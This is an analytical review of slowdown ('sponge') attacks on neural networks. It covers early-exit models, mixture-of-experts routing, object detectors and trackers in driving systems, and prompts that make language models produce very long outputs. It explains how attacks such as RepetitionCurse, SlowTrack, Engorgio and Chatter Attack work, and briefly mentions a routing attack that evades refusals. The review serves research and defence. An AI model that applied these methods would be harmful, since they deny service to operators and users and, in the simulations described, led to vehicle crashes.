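The standard defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which engineers add attacked images with the correct labels to the training data. Hong and colleagues tried it on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary misclassification attacks raised the efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to 0.33 and the accuracy from 13% to 70%. But on normal images the efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.61 and the accuracy from 89% to 72%, so the defence preserves some of the computational saving under attack but reduces it on normal inputs.

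Training on DeepSloth images did better on speed, with an efficacy of 0.74 on normal images and 0.44 under attack. Accuracy on normal images was still only 72%, and under one misclassification attack it dropped to 14%. Adding both kinds of images to the training data brought the efficacy back down to 0.61 and 0.33. So adversarial training provides some protection, but in these tests it always lowered accuracy by 16 or 17 percentage points. Hong and colleagues suggest that operators instead flag users whose inputs continue past the early exits unusually often. That wouldn't help against an attacker who tampers with the training data so that the finished network rarely exits early for anyone.

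### Early exits in language models

Some language models that classify text also use early exits. Most of the research concerns BERT and its relatives. The typical setup has 12 layers, with an exit after each of the first 11. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called SAME slowed four models in this family by up to five times. An input can be slowed fivefold only if it normally uses a fifth of the network or less.

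*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) compares three stopping rules. DeeBERT stops when the entropy is low. PABEE stops when several internal classifiers in a row agree. PastFuture combines the predictions of earlier exits with estimates of what later ones will predict. The paper's attack, WAFFLE, pursues the same goal as DeepSloth by replacing words. It first removes each word in turn to measure how much the internal classifiers' confidence drops. Then, working down from the most influential word, it tries substitutes with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and keeps the one that brings the classifiers' outputs closest to uniform.

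On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the stronger version of WAFFLE cut DeeBERT's efficacy from 0.35 to 0.10, PABEE's from 0.31 to 0.06 and PastFuture's from 0.50 to 0.07. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 51% and 62%. Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable, though part of the difference arises because PastFuture saves more computation when not under attack, so its efficacy can fall further. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, WAFFLE cut the efficacy of all three by roughly two-thirds.

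Researchers disagree about whether ordinary text attacks, which aim only at wrong answers, also slow these models down. Coalson and colleagues say they have little effect, but Gu and colleagues describe a study of multi-exit BERT in which several such attacks caused slowdowns as a side effect, because the model's confidence went up and down from layer to layer. Differences in the stopping rule may explain much of the conflict. In Coalson and colleagues' measurements, an ordinary attack called TextFooler left DeeBERT's efficacy nearly unchanged on most tasks and raised it on one, but more than halved PastFuture's on three of five tasks. A rule that depends on agreement between layers is probably easier to disrupt by accident.

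It is less clear what makes a sentence slow to process. Coalson and colleagues found no relation between the share of words that WAFFLE changed and the number of extra layers the network used. Of 100 successful examples, 84 had a subject and verb that no longer agreed, and 31 had a changed name. But texts from the ordinary attacks had the same features and mostly did not cause slowdowns, so bad grammar can't be the whole explanation.

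WAFFLE also transfers poorly between different models. On RTE, sentences computed on one BERT model halved the efficacy of another with the same stopping rule, but sentences computed on BERT barely affected the related model ALBERT, whose efficacy fell from 0.22 to 0.21. The researchers also tested 1,000 random words to find one that would slow down any text. The best word reduced efficacy by 9% when placed before every sentence and by 18% when repeated.

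Adversarial training failed more clearly here than with images. The retrained models hardly ever exited early, with an efficacy of about 0.04, so there were almost no computational savings for an attack to remove. The researchers then relaxed the stopping rule to force earlier exits. One model reached an efficacy of 0.65 on RTE, but its accuracy was 53%, close to what guessing between the two possible answers would give.

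Correcting the attacked text worked better. Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks before passing them to PastFuture. The average exit moved from layer 11.5 to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other, and accuracy rose by 12 and 24 percentage points. Corrections from the grammar checker Grammarly made almost no difference. However, ChatGPT uses far more computation per text than BERT does, so running it on every input would use much more computation than the early exits save.

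### Image patches that a transformer can drop

Vision transformers are image models that cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Every token exchanges information with every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 196 tokens and 38,416 pairs. If the model drops half of the tokens as unimportant, such as patches of empty sky, 9,604 pairs remain, and the total work done on individual tokens halves.

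Attackers can try to make every patch look important. Gu and colleagues describe two such attacks on the same three efficient transformers. DeSparsify makes small changes across the whole picture so that the model keeps all its tokens, which raised the number of operations by 44% to 100% without changing the answer. If the attack did restore the full computation, dropping tokens had been saving between 31% and 50% of it. SlowFormer instead uses a visible patch, which can be as small as 2% of the image, or a square about 32 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 picture. The attacker computes the patch once and can paste it into any picture to push the model towards its maximum computation. DeepSloth's reusable perturbation was weak, but it had to stay almost invisible, unlike SlowFormer's patch.

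Some language models skip unimportant words in a similar way. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called No-Skim prevents this and makes the models do two to three times as many operations.

### Experts that all wait for the busiest one

Another way to save computation, used in many large language models, is the mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the k highest-scoring ones. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Since k is fixed, an attacker cannot make the model use more experts per token, but can exploit the way operators spread the experts over several GPUs. All the GPUs have to finish a layer before the next step can start, so the busiest GPU determines how long the layer takes.

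Suppose eight GPUs hold one Mixtral expert each, and 1,000 tokens arrive. Each token goes to two experts, which makes 2,000 pieces of work, or 250 per GPU if they spread evenly. If all the tokens go to the same two experts, two GPUs have 1,000 pieces each and six do nothing. The total amount of work is unchanged, but the layer takes up to four times as long. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, give the general limit as

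maximum imbalance = min(k, e) / (k / g)

where g is the number of GPUs and e the number of experts on each. For Mixtral on eight GPUs this is 1 / (2/8) = 4.

RepetitionCurse makes a mixture-of-experts model use its experts unevenly by sending prompts that repeat a single token. The router chooses experts based on the model's internal representation of each token. Copies of the same token have nearly identical representations, so they go to the same experts. Developers penalise uneven use of experts during training, but nothing enforces this balance in operation. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no lengthy search. When each GPU holds only one expert, nearly any token works.

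Huang and colleagues measured the time to the first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer begins. The table shows how much this wait grew when half or all of the requests processed together were attacks.

| Model | Experts used per token | 8 GPUs, half attacks | 8 GPUs, all attacks | 32 GPUs, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 1.61 | 2.48 | not possible |
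| Llama-4-Scout | 1 of 16 | 1.50 | 1.91 | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 2.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 1.07 | 1.22 | not tested |

The attacker can't choose which experts the repeated token goes to. With Qwen3 on eight GPUs, the token's eight experts usually sit on several GPUs, so the load stays fairly even. Spreading the model over more GPUs leaves fewer experts on each and makes the imbalance worse, so operators who use many GPUs to gain speed are more exposed.

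Gu and colleagues cite a slowdown of 3.06 times for Mixtral-8x7B. This figure comes from a different test, in which Huang and colleagues sent 100 normal and 100 attack prompts to a commercial service and timed their own requests, not those of other customers. Normal prompts took 5.3 seconds on average and attack prompts took 25.8, a slowdown of almost 4.9 times. The 3.06 figure is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Imbalance alone cannot easily explain the average slowdown, because the formula gives Mixtral a limit of 4 on eight GPUs and no more on two or four. Something else in the service, such as queues or caching, probably contributed. The tests on the researchers' own hardware, where the slowdown was at most about 2.5 times, are better evidence for the mechanism.

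Huang and colleagues also tested three defences. The first puts the experts that attract the most repeated tokens on separate GPUs. It reduced their measure of concentration by 36.7% for one model on 16 GPUs, but had no effect on Llama-4-Scout, which sends each token to a single expert and so leaves nothing to separate. The second is an existing load balancer that periodically moves experts according to recent traffic. It helped only slightly, even when that traffic included the attack, reducing the concentration for Qwen3 on 32 GPUs from 0.38 to 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the fixed placement.

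The third defence rejects prompts with very low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. The researchers consider it impractical because computer code also scores low and the filter needs a second language model. However, at 2,048 tokens, the attack prompts scored 1.08, code 4.0 and natural text 10.4, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold between attack prompts and code. Counting repeated tokens might work without a second model. An attacker could respond with more varied prompts, but the paper doesn't show how much of the slowdown would remain.

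Gu and colleagues list a second attack on routers, *Misrouter*, with a slowdown of two to four times. However, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) state that *Misrouter* is meant to obtain harmful answers by steering tokens towards experts that are less likely to refuse. RepetitionCurse is therefore much firmer evidence that routing can cause delays.

### How much an attacker can gain

For early exits, skipped layers and dropped tokens, the same calculation gives the most an attack can achieve. If a network normally saves a share s of its full cost, and the attack takes back a share r of that saving, the cost grows by a factor of

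(1 − s + r · s) / (1 − s)

With r = 1 this becomes 1/(1 − s), which is 2 for a network that saves half and 5 for one that saves 80%. A large reported factor therefore implies that the network was saving a great deal on the inputs used for comparison. Gu and colleagues cite EREBA, an attack that raised the energy use of adaptive image networks by up to 2,000%, to 21 times the normal level. If the ceiling applies, the network must have been using less than 5% of its full energy on the normal input.

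A few adaptive designs have no built-in maximum amount of computation. Neural ODEs, for example, compute their output by solving a differential equation in steps, and the solver takes more steps where the solution is harder to follow. Gu and colleagues report that inputs found by an attack called AntiNODE had 335% higher latency than normal ones. The number of steps is limited only by what the software permits.

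An operator can measure an early-exit network's worst-case running time before deployment by timing it with the exits switched off. If the hardware can handle every input at full depth, the attack wastes energy and money but does not stop the service. The danger is greater for a device that stays within its time or battery limits only because most inputs exit early.

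## Object detectors and trackers

The network inside a typical object detector runs the same layers on every picture, so methods that slow down adaptive networks don't work on it. The processing time varies in the next stage, where other software cleans up the network's list of boxes and follows the boxes from one video frame to the next. This software takes longer when there are more boxes, so attackers try to make the detector report objects that aren't there.

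### From camera frame to tracked objects

Most of the research concerns YOLO, a family of fast detectors that locate and label the objects in a picture in one pass. For a picture of 640 × 640 pixels, YOLOv5 always outputs 25,200 candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and a score for how likely it is to contain an object. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold, by default 0.25. In an ordinary street scene about a hundred boxes remain, and many mark the same few cars.

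Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. It measures how much two boxes coincide by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 × 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 square pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the candidates by score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring one and compute its IoU with every other candidate still on the list.
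3. Discard those whose IoU exceeds a limit, by default 0.45, because they probably mark the same object.
4. Go back to step 2 with the next candidate, until none is left.

If the boxes overlap heavily, each round discards many of them and the list shrinks fast. In the worst case no two boxes overlap, and each round shortens the list by only one box, the one it keeps. Then n candidates need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, as many as inserting n colliding items into a hash table. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) calls this worst case factorial, but the rounds it describes add up to the same quadratic total. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derives the quadratic growth and confirms it with timings. It also explains that common GPU software computes the IoU of all pairs before discarding any boxes, so the running time depends mainly on how many boxes go in.

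The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which gives each object a lasting identity and keeps a record of it, called a track. In every frame, the tracker predicts where each object should have moved, compares the predictions with the new boxes and pairs them up. With M tracks and N boxes (detections), the table of comparisons has M × N entries. Finding the best set of pairs can take time that grows with the cube of the larger of M and N, according to Gu and colleagues. A box that matches no track can start a new one. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a while, often 30 frames, because the object may only have passed behind something.

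### Flooding the detector with phantom boxes

Phantom Sponges is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame of a video. To find it, Shapira and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of three quantities:

- how far the rejected candidates score below the threshold, so that more of them pass
- the size of the boxes, because small boxes overlap less and NMS discards fewer of them
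- the mismatch between the objects detected with and without the pattern, so that the real objects stay visible

The researchers computed the pattern from 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others. Adding phantom objects makes it harder to preserve detections of the real ones. When the researchers did not try to preserve those detections, about 19,200 candidates reached NMS, and the detector found only 18% of the original objects. With a weaker pattern that protected them, there were 9,000 candidates, the detector found 77% of the original objects, and processing took 45% longer than normal. This pattern placed most of its phantoms near the edges of the image, where street scenes contain fewer objects.

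On traffic videos, the strongest pattern raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds and cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The attacked videos took about 2.5 times as long as the clean ones, an increase of about 150%, though Shapira and colleagues call it a 251% increase.

Overload computes a new perturbation for each picture and has the simpler objective of raising the candidates' scores. It divides the picture into a grid and puts more weight on cells that don't yet contain many phantoms. Chen and colleagues left out box size and overlap because they matter little to the running time. To check this, they attacked a small version of YOLOv5 and varied the IoU limit. With the strictest limit, the picture with the median running time took 200 milliseconds, and NMS kept 550 of its 20,579 boxes. When NMS kept every box, the median picture took 245 milliseconds and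 had 24,381 boxes.

The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. The time per frame in a video pipeline rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, and from 16 to 54 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Most of the attacked pictures had over 20,000 phantom boxes, close to the 25,200 the network can output, so these times are probably near the maximum for YOLOv5 on each machine.

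Chen and colleagues needed about three minutes on a data-centre GPU to compute 16 attacked pictures, or 11 seconds each. That is too slow for live video, so Overload is better evidence of how slow a detector can become than of a practical attack. Phantom Sponges avoids this problem by using a fixed pattern, but the attacker still needs a way to insert the pattern between the scene and the detector. Both attacks require the exact model's weights. Attackers can also flood NMS by tampering with the detector itself, either with a backdoor or by flipping single bits in its weights, as in *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025).

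### Why 36,000 times as many pairs take less than three times as long

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, presents Groundswell, a faster way to compute a pattern like that of Phantom Sponges. Groundswell protects the real objects by leaving the middle of the image unchanged. In a collection of driving images, a middle band covering 30% of the image contained over 71% of the objects. Each round of optimisation took about 50 seconds, compared with 250 for Phantom Sponges, and the effect on the detector was about the same.

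When phantom objects could be added anywhere in the picture, the number of candidates on YOLOv5 rose from 101 to about 19,000. This raised the number of possible pairs about 36,000-fold, from 5,050 to about 180 million. But non-maximum suppression (NMS) took only 18 times as long, rising from 1.7 to 30.7 milliseconds, and the total time per picture rose 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

A simple formula accounts for most of the difference:

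NMS time = fixed time + time per pair × number of pairs

The attack added 29 milliseconds for 180 million pairs, or about 0.16 nanoseconds per pair. A GPU can be this fast because it compares many pairs at once. At the same rate, the 5,050 pairs in a normal picture would take less than a microsecond, so nearly all of the normal 1.7 milliseconds must be fixed time, such as the time to start each operation on the GPU. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on the Jetson, where the time was flat for small numbers of boxes and grew quadratically for large ones. The rest of the difference arises because NMS normally takes only 11% of the total time, and the attack doesn't slow the other 89%.

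The same formula explains why newer detectors are less affected. YOLOv8 outputs at most 8,400 candidates for a picture of this size, a third as many as YOLOv5, and so a ninth as many pairs. Groundswell raised YOLOv8's total time only from 12.8 to 18.2 milliseconds, and the later YOLOv11's from 15.3 to 20.9.

Xia and colleagues say that the attack on YOLOv5 increased candidates more than 300-fold and time by 250%, but their measurements come to 188-fold and 172%, as Gu and colleagues point out in their survey. Xia and colleagues also say that the attack exceeds a 30-millisecond limit for highly automated cars, although Gu and colleagues note that no single such limit exists. The version that took 41.4 milliseconds preserved only 18% of the original objects, while a version that preserved 64% took 24.0 milliseconds. On this GPU, the attack therefore could not exceed the limit while remaining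 inconspicuous.

The proposed ways to deliver the pattern are a sticker on the camera lens or a projector, but it was tested only on digital pictures. In one experiment, darkening the pictures by a fifth of the brightness range cut the candidates from about 15,500 to 6,100, which suggests the attack could be fragile outdoors. A pattern trained under varying brightness still produced about 9,600.

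### Phantom tracks that outlast their boxes

Many systems limit how many boxes the detector passes to the tracker, which caps the effect of phantom boxes in any single frame. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gets around this limit by exploiting the tracker's memory.

Suppose a tracker starts a track once it has detected an object in two consecutive frames and keeps a lost track for 30. SlowTrack divides the picture into regions and makes phantoms appear in the first region for two frames, so the tracker starts following them. It then moves on to the second region. The new phantoms are too far from the old ones to match, so the tracker starts new tracks while still holding the old ones. Shortly before the old tracks expire, the attack makes phantoms appear in the first region again for one frame. The tracker matches these to the old tracks and therefore keeps those tracks.

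If the detector can pass up to 300 boxes per frame to the tracker, the pool of tracks can approach 30 × 300 = 9,000. The tracker then has to compare 300 boxes with up to 9,000 tracks, or up to 2.7 million pairs per frame, even though no frame exceeds the 300-box limit. The attacker has to know the detector's weights but not the details of the tracker.

Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on digitally altered videos, using two video collections and three GPUs. On average, the altered videos added 453.8 times the normal tracking time and 28.4 times the normal time for the whole pipeline. The second figure is much lower because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time. Averaging the paper's whole-pipeline results in the same way gives an added time of about 17 times the normal total for Overload and 9 times for Phantom Sponges.

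The average of 453.8 is not very representative, because more than half of it comes from three measurements of the tracker FairMOT on one video collection. Without them, the average is about 210. For the combination that Ma and colleagues consider most practical, the total time per frame on one GPU rose from a normal time of about 21 milliseconds to 1,082.

SlowTrack also ruins the tracker's output. In a later test reported by Gu and colleagues, on a Jetson Orin running the ByteTrack tracker, the average pool grew from 20.5 tracks to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, a factor of 43. A standard accuracy score, which falls with missed objects, false tracks and swapped identities, dropped from 57.19 to 1.08. A monitor that checks whether the tracks make sense should therefore detect the attack.

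Ma and colleagues studied crashes by running Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator called LGSVL. In one scene another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car came to a junction with a stop sign. They inserted delays modelled on their earlier timings rather than showing the simulated car attacked pictures. With SlowTrack's delays, the car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%). It crashed in 41% of runs with Overload's delays, 20% with those of Phantom Sponges, and none without an attack.

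These results are good evidence that Apollo, as configured, can't cope with perception that runs a second late. They are weaker evidence about what an attack would do on a road, because the tests inserted only a delay, while hundreds of phantom objects might also make a real car brake or hand over control. Ma and colleagues also say it is unclear whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world. Confining the perturbation to a visible patch slowed the pipeline even more, but they again tested this only in digital videos.

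### Detectors that do without NMS

Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object, so they don't need NMS. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested whether this protects the whole pipeline. They attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, which always makes 300 predictions. For each detector, they computed a fixed pattern that creates widely spaced phantom boxes. They added the pattern digitally to recordings of real drives and timed the result on a Jetson Orin.

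The detectors' own running time changed by at most 1%. The tracker slowed down, but only modestly when each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255, a common limit for perturbations that people don't notice. With ByteTrack, the total time for detection and tracking grew by a factor of 1.47 for YOLOv10, 1.18 for YOLO26 and 1.09 for RT-DETR, and every frame met its 33-millisecond deadline. At this limit, only a tracker that also corrects for camera motion missed deadlines. It missed some even when the perturbation was half as strong, although its typical running time barely changed.

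Severe slowdowns required changing pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, an eighth of the brightness range. At that level, the total time for YOLOv10 with the OC-SORT tracker grew 13.54-fold, and every frame was late. The researchers treat this as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

The results also varied between versions of the pattern. Two patterns trained for RT-DETR under the same limit raised the number of boxes per frame from 22.8 to 36.8 and 65.4, with total slowdowns of 1.09 and 1.22 respectively. RT-DETR's fixed number of predictions didn't protect it in crowded scenes, where it reports far more boxes than the other two detectors even without an attack.

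Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues also tried passing only the highest-scoring boxes to the tracker. A limit of ten boxes per frame reduced RT-DETR's slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01, but in normal operation it lets through only 42% of the boxes. An attacker who knows the limit might also give the phantoms higher scores than the real objects, so that the limit removes the real ones.

### Projectors, lidar and messages between vehicles

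Two groups have used projectors to put phantom objects in front of a real camera. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes projecting patterns into driving environments and filming them from a car that was driving normally, slowing down or turning. Processing the videos took an average of 2.5 seconds per frame, with 1,918 tracks in the pool. Gu and colleagues give its collision rate in a simulator as 97%.

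The 2.5 seconds probably depend heavily on the tracker and computer. In SlowTrack's Jetson test, ByteTrack processed a pool of almost the same size in only 0.14 seconds. Still, the experiment shows that light in a real scene can fill a tracker with phantoms, which the purely digital tests could not show.

DetStorm (2025) divides the scene into zones, chooses the kind of phantom object that works best in each, and recombines the patterns as the scene changes. The survey reports a 506% average increase in detected objects and delays of up to 8.1 seconds. When Xia and colleagues ran a digital version against YOLOv5 on a desktop GPU, the detector took 41.1 milliseconds, about the same as under Groundswell. A delay of several seconds must therefore come from slower hardware or from parts of the pipeline other than NMS.

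Cars can also detect objects with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Software converts these points into a form that a network can process, but some of the steps have no usable gradient. SlowLiDAR replaces those steps with smooth approximations while it searches for small changes to the cloud that increase the running time. According to the survey, it slowed down six lidar pipelines. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that these tests were digital and used KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings.

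Some experimental vehicles combine their own sensor data with data from other vehicles nearby. CP-FREEZER sends such a vehicle messages that take very long to combine. Gu and colleagues report that it increased the total delay more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and succeeded in every attempt on a real test vehicle. No other attack in this group was tested on a vehicle. CP-FREEZER needs neither a projector nor access to the victim's camera, but it works only on vehicles that accept messages of this kind, and few cars on the road do so today.

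| Attack | What it slows down | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | NMS | Digitally altered pictures and videos |
| Overload | NMS | Digitally altered pictures, timed on a Jetson and larger GPUs |
| Groundswell | NMS | Digitally altered pictures, timed on desktop GPUs |
| SlowTrack | Tracker | Digitally altered videos; crashes in a simulator |
| TrackFlood | Tracker | Digitally altered recordings, timed on a Jetson |
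| SlowPerception | NMS and tracker | Real projections filmed by a camera; collisions in a simulator |
| DetStorm | Camera perception as a whole | Real projections, timed on physical hardware |
| SlowLiDAR | Lidar detection | Digitally altered lidar recordings |
| CP-FREEZER | Combining data from several vehicles | On a test vehicle |

### How well the NMS attacks hold up

EVADE, a study by Monteuuis and colleagues, examined whether attacks on NMS would work outside the conditions of the original papers. It tested the four attacks with public code: Phantom Sponges; a refinement of Phantom Sponges by Schoof, Koffas and colleagues; Overload; and Daedalus, an older attack that mainly aims to fill the output with false objects. The tests covered 15 YOLO models, three datasets, three file formats for deploying models, seven hardware platforms and three defences. Gu and colleagues describe the study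 at length in their survey.

None of the attacks transferred from one YOLO version to another, or between model sizes within a version. The fixed patterns also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. The attacks still worked after a change of file format, and Overload also worked on models that store their numbers with less precision.

The original papers contain similar findings about transfer. A pattern that Shapira and colleagues computed for YOLOv5 produced only 5 to 10 candidates on two older versions, fewer than a normal picture does. When they computed one pattern against all three versions together, it produced 11,800 to 14,500 candidates on each. An attacker may therefore be able to slow down several known models with one pattern, but probably not an unknown one.

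How much this protects a real system depends on whether its model is secret. Xia and colleagues point out that anyone can download the weights of widely used detectors, including those in some open-source driving software. The attack in *Steal Now and Attack Later* assembles phantom objects from reusable parts without knowing the victim's model. According to the survey, it fooled several common detectors and Google's commercial image service for less than a dollar per picture. Those tests counted false objects but did not time a deployed device, so they don't show that the attack causes a delay.

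EVADE bases its conclusion about hardware on separate timings of NMS. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long each platform took to process different numbers of artificial boxes, and compared the results with time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They concluded that no attack could exceed these limits if NMS ran on a GPU, because the models cap the number of boxes at about 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. With NMS on a CPU, the processing time could reach 2 seconds in an attack on YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second for YOLOv8.

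This agrees with Groundswell's timings on desktop GPUs but is harder to reconcile with the 230 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on a Jetson NX. Differences in NMS software or GPU performance could explain the conflict. The time limit also matters, since an attack that stays under 100 milliseconds can still exceed a 30-millisecond limit.

All three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes output by NMS. The most prominent defence lowered the maximum number of output boxes from the default of 300 to 10. This cut the average output under the four attacks from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, compared with 5 for normal pictures under the same limit.

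But the output count is a poor measure of how long NMS took, because the software applies this limit after NMS has processed all the candidates. If 19,000 candidates go in and the limit is 10, NMS still has to process all 19,000, even though at most 10 boxes come out. In Overload's test with different IoU thresholds, cutting the output from over 24,000 boxes to 550 shortened the median time by less than a fifth. To show that a defence prevents the delay, Monteuuis and colleagues would have had to report the number of candidates entering NMS or the time NMS took.

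The lower limit does help the tracker, which receives at most ten boxes per frame. But phantom tracks can build up over many frames, and SlowTrack still worked in a test with a limit of 500. Gu and colleagues also note that EVADE covers only one family of detectors and leaves out DetStorm, which had no public code. EVADE's strongest result is that a slowdown measured on one model and dataset does little to predict the slowdown on another.

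## Making generative models produce longer outputs

The most direct way to make a language model write more is to lower the probability of the end-of-sequence token at each decoding step.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the probability is the same number q at every round, and that the operator cuts the output off after R tokens. Then

average length = (1 − (1 − q)^R) / q

If a model has a 0.5% chance of producing the end-of-sequence token at each step and an output limit of 4,096 tokens, its average output is 200 tokens. Making the end-of-sequence token ten times less likely raises the average to 1,742, and making it a hundred times less likely raises it to 3,704. The average cannot exceed 4,096, so an attack can multiply it by at most 4,096/200, or about 20.

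In a real model the probability varies a great deal. It is usually close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a complete answer. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, lower it everywhere at once, because nobody knows beforehand where the model will try to stop. They minimise

L = p₁(end) + p₂(end) + … + p_S(end)

where pᵢ(end) is the probability of the end-of-sequence token after the first i tokens, and S is the greatest length allowed for the prompt and output together.

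### Translators, captions and speech

NMTSloth (2022) applied this idea to machine translation by searching for very small changes to an input sentence that delay the end-of-sequence token. In the paper's tests on three public translators, changing a single character or token raised running time by between 85% and 3,153% on a CPU, and by between 76% and 1,953% on a GPU. On a mobile device, the altered sentences drained more than 30 times as much battery as normal ones.

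Of the 1,455 translation models that NMTSloth's developers checked on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, 1,370 had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than most sentences need. An increase of 3,153% is a factor of about 32.5. If every token takes the same time, a translation that normally has 17 tokens would take about that many times as long if it ran to a limit of 550.

NICGSlowDown used slightly altered pictures to raise the latency of image captioning by up to 484%. SlothSpeech made speech recognition up to 40 times slower with small changes to the recording.

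One-character changes work less well on newer language models. LLMEffiChecker, which extends NMTSloth's method to language models, originally raised latency by 325% to 3,244% on average. When Dong and colleagues then tried it on seven models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the altered prompts led to shorter outputs than normal prompts did on five of them. They suspect that recent models cope better with typing errors.

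### Engorgio

Engorgio, an attack by Dong and colleagues, builds a new prompt instead of altering an existing one. The attacker represents each position in the prompt as a weighted mix of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then uses gradients to adjust the weights. Over at most 300 steps, each mix typically settles on one token.

The attacker optimises the prompt together with an imagined output, then keeps only the first 32 tokens as the prompt. This works only if the model's real output roughly matches the imagined one. Engorgio therefore adds a second term to the objective, which rewards texts in which the model itself would have predicted each token.

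The tests covered 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On the fine-tuned models, between 60% and 100% of the outputs reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. These results depend on a low temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. When Dong and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, the average length fell from 944 to 406 tokens for Samantha and from 1,022 to 514 for StableLM. Most outputs were either close to the limit or very short. The short ones occurred because the model sometimes replied only that it didn't understand. Adding a plain request for a long answer before the optimised tokens brought StableLM's average back to 885.

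Someone who sends prompts directly to a model's programming interface can often choose the temperature. Someone attacking a finished application usually can't.

Engorgio also works less well without the victim's weights. Gu and colleagues report that prompts computed on a base model, which has learned only to continue text, made the outputs of models fine-tuned from it 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Computing one prompt for LLaMA-7B takes about 165 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and the attacker can then reuse the prompt.

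In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried Engorgio on three newer models and got outputs only 1.2 to 3.6 times as long. They used mathematics problems, which have a natural end point once the model has found the answer. They were also comparing Engorgio with their own attack, so they may have tuned Engorgio less carefully.

### Why repetition lasts

An attack that suppresses the end-of-sequence token has to keep working for thousands of rounds, while the prompt becomes a shrinking part of the text the model is continuing. According to Gu and colleagues, control over this token weakens as the output grows.

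LoopLLM (2025) lengthens outputs by making the model repeat itself. Language models readily continue patterns, so after several copies of a phrase they predict another with near certainty. Each copy strengthens the pattern, so the loop continues even if the prompt has lost its influence. The end-of-sequence token stays improbable because the next token of the phrase takes almost all of the probability.

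Gu and colleagues report that LoopLLM reached over 90% of the output limit, compared with about 20% for attacks that only delay the end of the output. The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with Engorgio's original results, though differences in models, temperatures and output limits may explain the discrepancy.

Loops of this kind can also occur without an attack. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes them as a general flaw of mainstream language models, similar to an infinite loop in a program, that keeps ordinary users waiting.

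### Chatter Attack

Chatter Attack targets reasoning models and produces long outputs without word-for-word repetition. Earlier attackers sometimes optimised a prompt to produce a long target text, such as the same greeting repeated 24 times. Miao and colleagues argue that this is unreliable because one unexpected token can change the rest of the output, so they set a target only for the opening words.

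They search for a 20-token prefix to put before the user's question. The search pursues three goals:

- The model should begin with a short phrase that casts doubt on the task or adds a complication.
- After words such as "wait" and "alternatively", the model should give a lot of weight to that opening phrase when it computes the next tokens.
- The model's predictions should stay uncertain, because they normally become more confident as it approaches an answer.

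The main test used R1-7b, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on school mathematics problems. With outputs limited to 16,384 tokens, the attack raised the average length from 424 to 13,346 tokens, a factor of 31.5. An attack that pursued only the first goal produced an average of 8,088 tokens. The full attack was weaker on other models, raising the average from 991 to 3,298 tokens on QwQ-32b and from 253 to 1,980 on gpt-oss-20b.

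Unlike *OverThink*, the attack often prevents a correct answer. R1-7b's accuracy fell from 99% to 70% on the school problems and from 93% to 16% on a harder collection, mainly because many outputs hit the limit before the model gave a final answer. In one example, the model was asked how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work. It mistook the meaningless prefix for part of the task, started trying to work out a non-existent encryption method, and hit the limit. Simple confusion may therefore explain as much of the effect as self-doubt.

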